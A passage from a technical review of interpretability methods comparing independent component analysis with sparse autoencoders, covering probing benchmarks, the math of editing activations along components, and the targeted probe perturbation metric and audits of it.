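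The choice of SAE also affects the comparison. Among the larger dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues trained for Gemma, the best at k = 1 were SAEs of the original ReLU design with more than 200 features active per token, more than researchers normally allow. ICA has no sparsity requirement, and all its components have some score at every token, which alone may give it an advantage over sparser SAEs in this test.

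ICA may do well with a few features partly because its components don't duplicate each other much. A large SAE often splits one concept into several narrower features, which Karvonen and colleagues suspect is why larger dictionaries tend to be worse at isolating concepts. The top five SAE features for World could therefore overlap heavily. ICA scores are uncorrelated across the fitting corpus, so five components should provide more varied information, although their averages over news articles can still correlate.

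Liu and Han conclude from the PCA comparison that non-Gaussianity is a more useful signal than variance for predicting concepts. This is reasonable, but the ranking step may have put PCA at a disadvantage. Ranking by the raw difference in means favours features whose values vary over a larger range. ICA scores all have variance 1, whereas ordinary PCA scores have very unequal variances, and Liu and Han don't mention rescaling them. Without rescaling, the ranking would tend to select high-variance directions for the k features, even if a low-variance direction separated the classes more cleanly.

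A better control would be to whiten the activations, apply a random rotation, split the coordinates into two sides and run the same test. Every coordinate would have variance 1, as in ICA, but there would be no search for non-Gaussian directions. If ICA still performed clearly better, that search would have to be the reason. Liu and Han didn't include this control.

### The comparison with raw activations

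The ICA study compares ICA features only with other sets of features, under the same limit on k. Someone who just wants an accurate classifier has no reason to accept that limit and can train a logistic regression on the whole activation. SAE probes have compared poorly with that baseline.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 binary classification datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose mean values at the last token of each text differed most between the two classes. They compared these with probes on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

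The study tested whether adding SAE probes to existing methods would help practitioners. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its result on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes as an option.

The researchers had expected SAEs to help most under difficult conditions, since a good set of features should make a concept easier to learn. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and randomly flipped some labels. On average, SAE probes brought no improvement in any of these settings.

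SAE probes also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUC dropped to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. Many ICA components also respond to particular words and could fail in the same way.

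These results are consistent with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that SAEs beat raw activations. Their raw baseline used only K individual entries of the residual stream, which are hard to interpret and carry little information on their own, while Kantamneni and colleagues let the raw probe use every entry. SAE features are better than raw entries when a probe may use only a few, but a probe that uses the entire activation is usually better still.

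SAEBench averages over all the tokens in a text, so a test on the last token alone may be unfair. Kantamneni and colleagues checked this on 60 of their datasets. Taking each SAE feature's maximum over the text raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the raw probes in that comparison were still limited to the last token. They then added a raw probe that learns two vectors, one that sets each token's weight and one used to predict the property from the tokens. With this baseline included, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from comparing a method that used the whole text with one that didn't.

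ICA has not yet been compared with this kind of baseline. Liu and Han's probing results don't include a dense probe on raw activations, and they cite Kantamneni and colleagues only when discussing future work on steering. The description "competitive with public SAEs" therefore compares ICA with features that usually perform worse than logistic regression.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect ICA probes to lose. A sparse probe on unsplit scores is a special case of a dense linear probe on the normalised activation, so it can't be more accurate with enough training data. It could win when data are scarce, because a probe with fewer weights overfits less, but scarce data didn't give SAE probes an overall advantage. The split features could also help through their absolute values, although a raw probe that weights tokens individually is not limited to averages either. A direct test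 would be easy to run because SAEBench has since added a version of sparse probing based on the 113 datasets, which Chanin found to be the most reliable metric in the audit.

### What a good probe can tell us

A less accurate probe can still be useful if a person can interpret it. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. The feature was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation, which led them to discover that the dataset was flawed because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They could also find this flaw with an ordinary logistic regression, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of general text and seeing that it, too, was most active on punctuation. The SAE feature took less work because tools for inspecting it already existed. ICA components,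 with their labels and example texts, could also help people find flaws in datasets.

A feature can score well as a probe without responding to the property being tested. One feature detected machine-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it was responding to punctuation. A feature can also be a good probe for a concept that its automatically generated description misses. One identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

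The World probe, which uses averaged scores, could do well just by counting certain words. An article that mentions presidents, troops and foreign capitals is probably about world affairs, and those words affect the model's activations even if the model doesn't represent the topic itself. Running the same test on the embedding layer would show how much of the accuracy comes from individual words, but Liu and Han did not report probing results for that layer.

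A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the label from the activations, but it cannot show that the model itself uses that information. The probe learns its weights from labelled articles after the model has finished training, and GPT-2 Small need not combine the components in the same way. To find out whether the model uses a component to predict the next word, researchers have to change the component's score and see how the model's output responds.

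## How is an activation edited along a component?

A network never computes ICA scores itself, so the only way to change a score is to change the activation behind it. The reading map R gives the scores, a researcher alters one of them, and the writing map D turns the new list back into an activation. The length and the mean, which the reading step took out, also have to go back in. For an activation h at one token in one layer, the procedure is:

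1. Record the length ‖h‖ and divide h by it.
2. Subtract the mean μ and read the scores, s = R(h/‖h‖ − μ).
3. Change the chosen score and leave the others alone. Call the new list s′.
4. Write the scores back and restore the mean: μ + Ds′.
5. Multiply by ‖h‖ to get the edited activation h′.
6. Put h′ in place of h and let the model run on from there.

*Future projects* outlines the same route as a plan for steering models.

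There is a shorter way to write this. When R is square and invertible, D is its ordinary inverse, so Ds is exactly h/‖h‖ − μ. Substituting this into steps 4 and 5 makes the mean cancel:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ D(s′ − s)

If only the score of component j changes, D(s′ − s) is the change in that score times d_j, the j-th column of D. Every edit of component j therefore moves the activation along the same line, and the kinds of edit differ only in how far they move it.

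The edited vector has to go back into the model at the same point where the scores were computed. The notes to the released fits, *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* and *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, specify the residual stream after each block and an exact revision of the model. The last layer of GPT-2 Small is easy to get wrong, because the Hugging Face library returns that layer's activation after a final normalisation step, while Liu and Han used the block's output from before that step. In the Gemma fit, every document starts with a special marker token that the fitting sample leaves out, so an edit meant for every position should skip that token.

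An edit also can't remove information that the model has already copied from the edited word to later words. If someone edits the activation for "after" in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, the model has had seven layers in which to copy information about "after" into the activations of later words. Editing in an earlier layer leaves fewer of these copies.

### Reading and writing directions differ

Each component has two directions, a row of R that reads its score and a column of D that changes it. They usually point different ways, and using the wrong one gives the wrong edit. A two-dimensional example makes this concrete. It starts from a centred activation and ignores the length. Let

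R = [[2, 0], [1, 1]] and D = [[0.5, 0], [−0.5, 1]]

where each inner bracket is a row. The first component has the reading direction (2, 0) and the writing direction (0.5, −0.5).

For example, the centred activation (1.5, 0.5) has a first score of 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 3 and a second score of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Removing the first component changes the scores from (3, 2) to (0, 2). Multiplying the new scores by D gives a first entry of 0.5 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0 and a second of −0.5 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, so the edited activation is (0, 2). Recomputing the scores from this activation gives 0 and 2, as intended.

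A simpler edit skips the scores and projects a direction out, subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it. The table shows the result for each direction.

| Edit | Activation | First score | Second score | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Set the first score to zero | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2.12 |
| Project out the reading direction | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
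| Project out the writing direction | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |

Projecting out the reading direction is the smallest change to the activation that brings the first score to zero. But the second score also depends on the activation's first entry, so it drops from 2 to 0.5. Projecting out the writing direction leaves the second score unchanged but only lowers the first from 3 to 2. The original activation is 3 × (0.5, −0.5) + 2 × (0, 1), and because the second term points partly against the first, the projection removes only one copy of the writing direction instead of three.

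In the whitened space, the reading direction r_j and the editing direction d_j of component j are the same, because the last step of ICA is a rotation. In the original space they usually differ, and d_j = Σr_j, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the normalised activations. (Whitening makes RΣRᵀ the identity matrix, so for a full fit ΣRᵀ is the inverse of R.) The two directions are parallel only when r_j is a PCA direction.

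A linear probe's weights are also a reading direction. Adding them to an activation raises the probe's output but usually changes other scores too.

### The length of the edited activation

The edited activation h′ can differ in length from h, even after multiplying by ‖h‖ in step 5. The normalised activation has length 1 before the edit and some length c after it, so h′ has length c‖h‖. Rescaling h′ can restore the original length, but the difference formula then no longer holds exactly.

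Either way, the scores will be slightly off when someone reads them again, because reading starts by dividing out the length. The second reading gives

s″ = s′/c − (1 − 1/c)Rμ

For example, if an edit sets a score to zero, c is 1.1 and the component's entry in Rμ is 5, the score ends up at −0.45. This is harmless if the aim was to remove a score of 20, but not if the score must be exactly zero.

Liu and Han don't specify how they restore the activation's length. They define D as mapping scores back to "the normalized fitting space", and say that their benchmark edit passes the modified scores through the inverse and returns the activation to the model. The usage notes for the released fits cover only `analyze` and `transform`, which read scores but don't edit them. Anyone who reuses the fits for editing should therefore add an explicit step to restore the length, and test it.

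Leaving the step out would be a serious error. If h has length 100, the model would receive a vector of length around 1. GPT-2 Small rescales the residual stream before passing it to each block, so the next block's output would barely change. But the model adds that output to the residual stream, where it would be much larger than everything the earlier layers had added.

Normalisation also roughly limits the size of an edit. In a full fit, the squared lengths of D's columns add up to the total variance of the normalised activations, which can't exceed 1 because each normalised activation has length 1. With 768 components, the root-mean-square length of a column is therefore at most 1/√768, or about 0.036, so changing one score by one standard deviation typically moves the activation by less than 4% of its length.

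Edits to rare components can be far larger. The "after" component scores −22.7 on "The puppy ran after the ball". If its column has length 0.036, setting that score to zero moves the activation by 82% of the activation's length. Editing a single component can therefore change the activation substantially, though the exact amount depends on the column's actual length.

### Ways to change a score

The table applies the main operations to that score of −22.7.

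| Operation | New score | Result | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | +22.7 |
| Rescaling by one half | s/2 | −11.35 | +11.35 |
| Adding a fixed amount, here 5 | s + 5 | −17.7 | +5 |
| Reversing the sign | −s | +22.7 | +45.4 |
| Replacement | The score from another input | +1.5 | +24.2 |

Rescaling multiplies the score by a chosen factor. A factor between 0 and 1 weakens the component, and a factor above 1 strengthens it. Rescaling mostly affects tokens where the component was already active, because scores near zero hardly change. Ablation is rescaling by 0, and reversal is rescaling by −1.

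Adding a fixed amount to a component's score changes it by the same number of standard deviations at every token, whether or not the component was active there. This is a version of activation steering. *Steer2Edit* (2026), a paper on turning steering into edits of a model's weights, describes ordinary steering as adding a semantic direction, computed as a difference of means, to the residual stream while the model runs. The ICA version adds ‖h‖ times a multiple of d_j, so the change is larger for longer activations. It is also meant to change one score and leave the rest unchanged. A difference of means will normally change many scores at once, but it may be closer to the concept if the concept is spread over many components.

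Reversing the sign of a component's score doesn't negate its meaning for most components. If an on-off feature is on at 1% of tokens, reversal turns its "on" score of 9.95 into −9.95, which no token ever has. Reversal switches "on" to "off" only if the feature is on at half of all tokens, with scores of +1 and −1. If a component's two sides respond to different text, reversal might swap one topic or word for another, but predicting the result would require labeling both sides.

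Replacement takes the new score from a second input. The +1.5 in the table comes from the word "through" in the control sentence about the puppy. An advantage of replacement is that the model produced this value itself, though in a different sentence.

An established version of this edit uses an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues include a test called RAVEL, which encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with an SAE and copies some of the feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A trained mask selects which features to copy. The test then decodes the edited features and inserts the result into the residual stream. The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language.

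A natural test with ICA would be to copy the financial component's layer 6 score from the first "bank" in Maya's story to the one that means a grassy bank. The number of copied scores matters because, in a full fit, copying all 768 replaces the activation's entire direction and keeps only its length, so the result would not depend on using ICA.

### Removing one side

An edit can also treat a component's positive side f⁺ and negative side f⁻ separately. Liu and Han's editing code recombines them into a score s = f⁺ − f⁻ before writing back to the activation. Setting f⁺ to zero changes a score of +4 to 0 and leaves a score of −4 unchanged, so the new score is min(s, 0). Setting f⁻ to zero instead gives max(s, 0), and setting both to zero ablates the whole component.

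This lets a researcher remove one side without disturbing the other when the two respond to different things. The choice of side matters a great deal for a rare on-off feature. If the feature is on at 1% of tokens, removing the positive side lowers the component's value at those tokens from 9.95 to 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Removing the negative side leaves those tokens unchanged and raises the value at the other 99% from −0.10 to 0, a small change that has little to do with the component's label.

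Removing one side of a component also shifts its average score. A full component's scores average zero over the fitting corpus, but removing the positive side leaves only zeros and negative values. In the 1% example, the new average is about −0.10. The shift is larger for components that are often active on both sides.

### A score of zero is the average

Ablating a component means setting its ICA score to zero, which is its average over the fitting corpus. This is therefore mean ablation, and it changes nearly every token at least slightly, because scores are hardly ever exactly zero. Ablating an SAE feature also usually means setting it to zero, but most SAE features are already at zero on most tokens, so ablating one leaves those tokens unchanged.

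Ablating a component by setting its score to zero nearly switches off a rare on-off feature, because the feature's off score is already close to zero. If the feature is on half the time, however, ablation leaves every token halfway between on and off. This still removes the difference between on and off tokens, which is often the purpose. To switch the feature off, the researcher has to set the score to its off value, −1 in this case. Real components rarely have such a clear off value, but the most common score in the corpus would be a reasonable substitute.

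In a full fit, removing everything along the writing direction, including the average activation's contribution, means setting the score to minus the component's entry in Rμ. That value can be many standard deviations from zero, and it doesn't necessarily correspond to the absence of anything in the text.

The average also depends on the corpus. Pile-10k, the text used for fitting, includes code, legal documents and patents as well as prose. A component for geopolitical conflicts presumably averages well above zero in articles about world affairs, so setting it to zero there makes them less geopolitical than is usual for such articles. For questions about news, the average over news articles is a better neutral value.

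Ablation also removes only one coordinate, so it may not remove the whole concept. Other components can carry related information, even though their scores are uncorrelated over the fitting corpus. After the financial component is ablated, the components for investment or for the dollar sign may still distinguish one use of "bank" from another.

### Fits with fewer components than dimensions

So far, R has been square. When a fit returns fewer components than the activation has dimensions, R has no ordinary inverse, and many activations have the same scores. The pseudoinverse gives the shortest centred activation with the required scores, which means that any part of the centred activation that doesn't affect the scores is set to zero.

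The step-by-step procedure and the difference formula then give different results. Suppose a two-dimensional fit has one component, with R = [2, 0] and the column (0.5, 0) as its writing map. The centred activation (1.5, 0.5) has a score of 3, and writing that score back unchanged gives (1.5, 0), which loses the second entry even without an edit. If the score is set to zero, the full procedure gives (0, 0), while the difference formula subtracts 3 × (0.5, 0) and gives (0, 0.5). Both results have a score of zero, but only the difference formula keeps the part of the activation that doesn't affect the score.

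So the difference formula is safer. With the full procedure, the missing part can change the model's behaviour, and it would be easy to attribute that change to the component by mistake. A simple check is to write the scores back unchanged and see whether the model's output changes. In a full fit, it should stay the same apart from rounding error.

Liu and Han describe passing the modified scores back through the inverse, which matches the procedure for a full fit. They acknowledge that edits in layers with reduced fits rely on a pseudoinverse reconstruction. This is more of a concern for Gemma 2 2B, because most of its layers in the study probably had reduced fits. The part of the activation missing from the reconstruction may be only a small share of the total variance, but it could still include rare features. The later releases for GPT-2 Small and Gemma avoid the problem because every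 layer has a full set of components.

In this example, the reading direction (2, 0) is the same as for the first component in the earlier example, but the writing direction has changed from (0.5, −0.5) to (0.5, 0). This is because a writing direction depends on which other scores the edit must keep fixed. Dropping the components that Liu and Han flag as unstable and recomputing the pseudoinverse from the remaining rows will therefore generally change the writing directions of the components that are kept. It is better to compute D once from the whole fit and use its columns for those components.

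### Badly conditioned maps

A matrix is badly conditioned if it stretches some directions far more than others. For an editing map, this means that a modest change in a score can require a huge change in the activation. Take

R = [[1, 0], [1, 0.01]] and D = [[1, 0], [−100, 100]]

The two reading directions are almost parallel, so an edit that raises the first score tends to raise the second by the same amount. To raise the first by 1 and keep the second fixed, the edit has to add (1, −100) to the activation.

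For a single component, the product ‖r_j‖‖d_j‖ measures the problem. It is the length of the edit divided by the length of the shortest move that would reach the same score if the other components' scores were free to change. The ratio is 1 when the reading and writing directions are parallel and grows as the angle between them approaches 90 degrees. In the first example it is 1.41, from the distances in the table (2.12 / 1.50), and in this example it is 100. It is also the largest factor by which ablation can magnify a small error in the activation, such as rounding.

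The conditioning of an ICA fit depends only on the whitening step, because a rotation doesn't stretch anything. The condition number of R is the ratio of the largest to the smallest standard deviation among the PCA directions that whitening rescales. If that ratio is 1,000, the product for a single component can reach about 500.

Length normalisation prevents any column of D from being longer than 1, so changing a score by one standard deviation never moves an activation by more than its own length. An edit of 100 units, as in the example, would need a score change of at least 100 standard deviations. But one standard deviation can still move an activation a lot along one component and very little along another, so comparing edits by the number of standard deviations is unreliable. Also reporting ‖h′ − h‖/‖h‖ is more informative. *Future projects* lists the quality and conditioning of the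 pseudoinverse among the things to check before relying on ICA edits outside benchmarks.

### Activations the model would not normally produce

A correctly computed edit can still produce an activation unlike any the model produces on its own. The later layers learned to process ordinary activations, so their response to an unusual one may be weak evidence of how they normally use the component. The risk is most obvious when an edit adds a large amount of the component or reverses the sign of its score. A researcher can catch these cases by comparing the new score with the component's range in the fitting corpus.

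Unusual combinations of scores are harder to detect, because each score can be ordinary on its own even if the combination never occurs. For instance, Gemma has a component for Turkish text in layer 24. Raising its score on an English word while holding the other scores fixed produces an activation that combines a high Turkish score with the English word's scores on every other component. Replacement can also create unusual combinations, because the new score comes from one real sentence and the remaining scores from another.

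Ablating many components at once doesn't avoid this either, even though it sets each one to its average. If every score in the layer is zero, the edited activation is ‖h‖μ. This points the same way for every token and is shorter than h, because the average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors. There may be no word in the corpus whose activation is near that point.

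## What happens to probes when a few components are removed?

Liu and Han tested ICA edits with targeted probe perturbation (TPP), another SAEBench test. The researcher removes a few features tied to one class of text, such as World news, and checks whether the probe for that class gets worse while the probes for the other classes keep working.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced TPP, a method for comparing SAEs. TPP builds on SHIFT, which removes an unwanted cue from a classifier. For example, a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman might rely on gender to tell the professions apart. A person using SHIFT inspects the SAE features that the classifier relies on and switches off those related to gender. SHIFT needs data with two overlapping labels, such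 as profession and gender, whereas TPP works on any set of texts sorted into several classes.

### Computing the score

On AG News, with its four topics, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train one linear probe per topic on the model's activations, to separate that topic's articles from a mix of the others.
2. For the target topic, rate every feature by multiplying two numbers. One is the dot product of the feature's writing direction and the probe's weights. The other is the feature's average value on the topic's articles minus its average on the rest.
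3. Set the N features with the highest ratings to zero.
4. Rebuild the activations and measure the accuracy of all four probes on them.
5. Repeat for each topic.

A feature gets a high rating if it raises the probe's output and is more active on the target topic, or if it lowers the output and is less active on that topic. Sparse probing uses only the difference in activity.

Let A_j be the accuracy of probe j before any edit, and A_ij its accuracy after removing the features for topic i. The drop is D_ij = A_j − A_ij, and with m topics

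TPP = average over i of [ D_ii − (1/(m−1)) Σ_{j≠i} D_ij ]

The first term is the intended damage and the second is the average unintended damage. This table uses invented numbers to show the calculation for World.

| Probe | Accuracy before | After removing World features | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Sports | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Business | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Science and technology | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

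The World probe loses 0.20 in accuracy and the three other probes lose 0.02 on average, so World's score is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. If the other topics score 0.26, 0.10 and 0.14, the TPP score is the mean of all four, 0.17.

Chanin describes the score in this averaged form, which is almost certainly the intended one. The equation in the 2024 paper uses maxima instead of averages and subtracts the old accuracy from the new one, so a drop in accuracy counts as negative. Taken literally, the equation would give better features lower scores, although higher scores are meant to be better.

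The highest TPP score possible in practice is a little under 0.5. If half the test articles belong to the topic, a probe with no information left is right half the time, so a probe that starts at 95% accuracy can lose only about 0.45. Removing every feature would reduce all the probes to guessing, and the score would fall to roughly zero.

The probe reads the same layer that the researcher edits. Karvonen and colleagues apply it directly to the SAE's output, and they report that the whole test takes seconds if the activations are already stored. They mention a way of rating features for a probe at a different layer, but only as an alternative that needs extra passes through the model. Chanin describes the probes in a summary as trained on SAE features instead of activations, which doesn't match the original paper. Liu and Han write that their code "returns the modified activation to the model",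 which could suggest that later layers process it, but they also say they follow the same protocol as for SAEs and mention no probe at a later layer.

### What an ablation does to a linear probe

The effect of an ablation on a same-layer probe follows from the edit formula. With a full set of components and the activation's length restored, setting the score of component j to zero changes the activation h by −‖h‖ s_j d_j. A linear probe with weights w and constant b outputs w·h + b, so its output changes by

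−‖h‖ s_j (w·d_j)

Suppose h has length 100, the component's score is 8, and w·d_j is 0.002 for the World probe. The ablation lowers that probe's output by 1.6. An article that had an output of 1.2 now has −0.4, so the probe no longer classifies it as World. If w·d_j is −0.0004 for the Sports probe, the same ablation raises the Sports output by 0.32, which changes the decision only for articles already close to the boundary.

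When several components are ablated at once, their shifts add up. If the probe reads an average over an article's tokens, its shift is the average of the tokens' shifts. Removing only the positive side of a component produces the same shift as removing the whole component at tokens with a positive score, and no shift at the others.

Every quantity in the formula is known before the edit. The activation comes from the layers below, d_j from the ICA fit, and w from the probe's training. Replacing GPT-2 Small's later layers with random weights therefore wouldn't change the TPP score. TPP measures whether the information that a probe uses for one class lies along a few writing directions that barely affect the other probes. It doesn't measure whether the model itself uses those directions.

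The formula also shows that, apart from differences in activation length, a feature's rating in step 2 is the amount by which ablating it would shrink the gap between the probe's average output on the topic and its average output elsewhere. The test therefore picks the features whose ablation should damage the target probe most, so some intended damage is almost guaranteed. The unintended damage is more informative because the test doesn't use it to select features.

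Large intended damage is possible even in a poor basis. In a full ICA fit, the components' ratings add up to roughly the whole gap, but some are negative. If 100 components have a rating of 0.03 each and another 80 have a rating of −0.025 each, the gap is 3 − 2 = 1, and ablating the 100 positive ones removes three times the gap. The same arithmetic applies to a randomly rotated basis.

Karvonen and colleagues saw something similar when they skipped an optional step in which a language model discards features that look unrelated to any of the classes. Without that filter, an SAE with random, untrained weights did relatively well on TPP. They attribute this to its density, since about 9,000 of its features were active at once in a model with only 2,304 dimensions. ICA is dense too, and Liu and Han didn't test a random rotation here either, so it is unclear how much of ICA's TPP score comes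 from density.

Removing even a perfectly clean feature can damage the probes for other topics, because the topics exclude each other. For example, a Sports probe can use words about presidents and troops as evidence against Sports. Removing the World features will then make some World articles look slightly more like Sports, and the Sports probe may misclassify them. These errors lower the features' TPP score, although they result from how the Sports probe classifies articles.

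### ICA against public SAEs

Liu and Han ran TPP on the same three models as before, using SAEBench's two TPP datasets. They split each component into two sides, as they did for sparse probing, and counted each side as one of the N features. They averaged the scores over layers and datasets and plotted them against N, next to the scores of public SAEs.

In all three models, ICA does best relative to the SAEs at small and medium N. Its intended damage rises quickly after the first few ablations, while its unintended damage stays comparatively small. At large N, the SAEs catch up and sometimes overtake it.

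Liu and Han explain the crossover by the size of the feature sets. A full GPT-2 Small fit has 768 components, or 1,536 sides, so removing 500 sides removes about a third of them. Removing 500 features from an SAE dictionary of 16,000 removes only about 3%. Removals from the SAE can therefore continue to target features that relate to World, while removals from ICA soon include components that the other topics also depend on. The share would still be high for Gemma, where most layers in the study probably had at most 1,152 components, making 500 sides at least about 22% of the total in such a layer.

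This explanation fits the curves, but it also means that the same N can represent different amounts of change for the two methods. Removing ten ICA sides may change an activation far more than removing ten SAE features, because many of those features are inactive on any given token. In GPT-2 Small, ablating ten whole components with average column lengths and typical scores would move an activation by up to about 11% of its length (√(10/768)).

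Larger edits can raise a TPP score without being more selective. Suppose an edit lowers the target probe's accuracy by 0.02 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.004, for a score of 0.016. If an edit twice as large doubles both drops, the score doubles to 0.032, although the ratio of intended to unintended drops is still five to one. Liu and Han don't report the size of their edits, so some of ICA's lead at small N could come from removing more of the activation.

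They also left PCA out of this test because ICA and SAEs had done best at sparse probing. But TPP would have been a fairer comparison than sparse probing, whose ranking can favour features with large values and may have hurt PCA. TPP's rating doesn't depend on a feature's scale, since doubling a feature's values halves its writing direction and leaves the product unchanged. Without PCA or a random basis, the results can't show that ICA's edits are selective because it looks for non-Gaussian directions.

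### Chanin's audit

Chanin audited six SAEBench metrics in May 2026 and concluded that researchers should stop using TPP to evaluate SAEs, partly because its results were noisy. Chanin ran the test five times on each of several public SAEs, changing only the random seed. The table shows two of them, a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and an SAE with about 32,000 features in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. The threshold, which Chanin calculates as 3.93 times the standard deviation, is the smallest difference between two single runs that is reliable at the 95% level.

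| N | Gemma: mean (standard deviation) | Gemma: threshold | GPT-2: mean (standard deviation) | GPT-2: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 (0.010) | 0.039 | 0.021 (0.003) | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.094 (0.021) | 0.083 | 0.088 (0.006) | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.157 (0.022) | 0.086 | 0.147 (0.009) | 0.035 |
| 500 | 0.345 (0.010) | 0.039 | 0.337 (0.009) | 0.035 |

On Gemma at N = 50, the standard deviation is 23% of the score, and a competing method's score would have to differ by 0.083 for a comparison of one run from each to be informative. At N = 10, the required difference is larger than the SAE's score. GPT-2 Small's results are much less noisy, so a lead for ICA at small N is easier to trust there than on Gemma.

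Liu and Han average over layers, which should reduce the noise somewhat. However, they don't mention repeated runs with different seeds, and they give no numerical scores to compare with these thresholds.

Chanin also checked whether TPP gives higher scores to better features. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so for this check Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, and adapted TPP to groups of four related features. At N = 10, the usual setting, the correlation between an SAE's TPP score and how closely its directions matched the true ones was −0.03.

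The correlation rises to 0.46 at N = 100 and 0.60 at N = 500. But TPP correlates negatively with Chanin's second measure of quality, whether features are active at the right times, at all three values of N (−0.69, −0.57 and −0.49). The near-zero result at N = 10 may also be specific to one set of artificial data. On three variants of that data, the correlation with matching directions was between 0.65 and 0.77, although each variant had only nine SAEs, including deliberately broken ones and a perfect one.

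The last problem appeared when Chanin scored four SAEs during training on 1.5 billion tokens of text. As training went on, the TPP scores of all four fell at N = 50 and above but rose at N = 10 and below.

Karvonen and colleagues found that TPP scores, measured by removing up to 50 features, increase during training. The score may climb quickly at the start and then drift down, which would make this finding compatible with Chanin's downward trends. Karvonen's SAEs trained on only 200 million tokens, and the TopK ones reached 80% of their final score in the first tenth of that. Chanin's trends leave out the first 100 million tokens.

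Although TPP ranks reasonable SAEs poorly, it does detect incorrect writing directions, which sparse probing missed in the same test. Chanin shuffled the writing directions among a Gemma SAE's features, so that each feature was still active on the right text but pushed the activation in the wrong direction. Sparse probing accuracy hardly changed, going from 0.858 to 0.857. The TPP score at N = 10 fell from 0.046 to 0.004, close to the 0.002 scored by a sparse SAE with random weights.

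In a footnote, Liu and Han acknowledge the audit and say that they don't treat TPP alone as a measure of feature quality. They interpret it together with sparse probing, human inspection of components and the overlap between ICA and SAE directions. That is a sensible way to judge ICA in general, but none of the other three involves an edit, so TPP is the only evidence in their study that ICA edits are selective.

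The audit doesn't refute the ICA result either. Chanin tested SAEs but not ICA, so nobody knows how noisy ICA's scores are, and the trend during training has no counterpart in an ICA fit. ICA's lead at small N also appears in three different models, which would be unlikely if it were only noise, though larger edits could also produce a consistent lead.

### The same test with matched edits

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) ran TPP with the size of the edits held equal, although not on ICA. In *The Signs Were Always There*, they argue that the individual entries of the residual stream are easier to interpret than most researchers assume, if one looks only at their signs. They define a feature as a set of entries whose signs follow the same pattern across tokens for one concept. For example, tokens for animals might usually be positive in certain entries and negative in others. They found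 422,645 such patterns in one layer of Gemma 3 4B without training a dictionary.

Nalagatla and colleagues compared these sign patterns with a Gemma Scope SAE for the same layer. They removed an SAE feature by subtracting its contribution from the activation, and removed sign patterns by subtracting the combination of the selected patterns that best fitted the activation. They rescaled each sign edit to match the length of the SAE edit for the same activation, because methods that change the activation more get higher TPP scores.

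The table shows the averages over three datasets and three seeds, with 95% confidence intervals for the difference.

| N | Edit, as a share of the activation's length | Sign patterns | SAE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.000 | 0.016 | −0.015 ± 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.000 | 0.019 | −0.018 ± 0.013 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.010 | 0.015 | −0.004 ± 0.007 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.015 | 0.013 | +0.002 ± 0.006 |
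| 20 | 1.8% | 0.022 | 0.023 | −0.001 ± 0.009 |
| 50 | 2.4% | 0.044 | 0.027 | +0.018 ± 0.017 |

The SAE removes a concept better with one or two features, the methods perform similarly with 5 to 20, and the sign patterns do better with 50. The advantage at 50 is uncertain because the interval for the difference barely excludes zero and the comparison uses only nine pairs of scores. All the scores are low, as expected for edits that change so little of the activation.

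This is the reverse of the ICA result, in which the SAEs did better as N grew. Both results fit Liu and Han's explanation about size, because in each case the larger set of features gains as N increases. The SAE's dictionary, with roughly 16,000 features, is much larger than the ICA basis but far smaller than the collection of sign patterns.

Removing ten SAE features changed the activation by 1.4% of its length here, while removing ten average ICA components in GPT-2 Small might change it by 11%. These are different models, and 11% is an upper estimate, but the gap is wide enough that ICA and SAEs should be compared again with edits of the same size. The rescaling that Nalagatla and colleagues used would work for ICA without changes.

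They also edited the model while it was running, which TPP doesn't require. Reversing the signs in a concept's pattern lowered the logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens) for that concept's words by an average of 5 to 22, depending on the model. Reversing random entries had no such effect. The drop appeared only after they had reversed roughly 200 to 500 entries. Pushing the signs towards the pattern didn't make the concept more likely.

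Making a model write about a concept required a different set of entries, identified from the model's output weights. These had almost nothing in common with the entries that were best for detecting the concept, with rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. If ICA components behave similarly, the components whose removal most damages a World probe may have little influence on whether the model writes about world affairs.

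## Do edits along components change what the model outputs?

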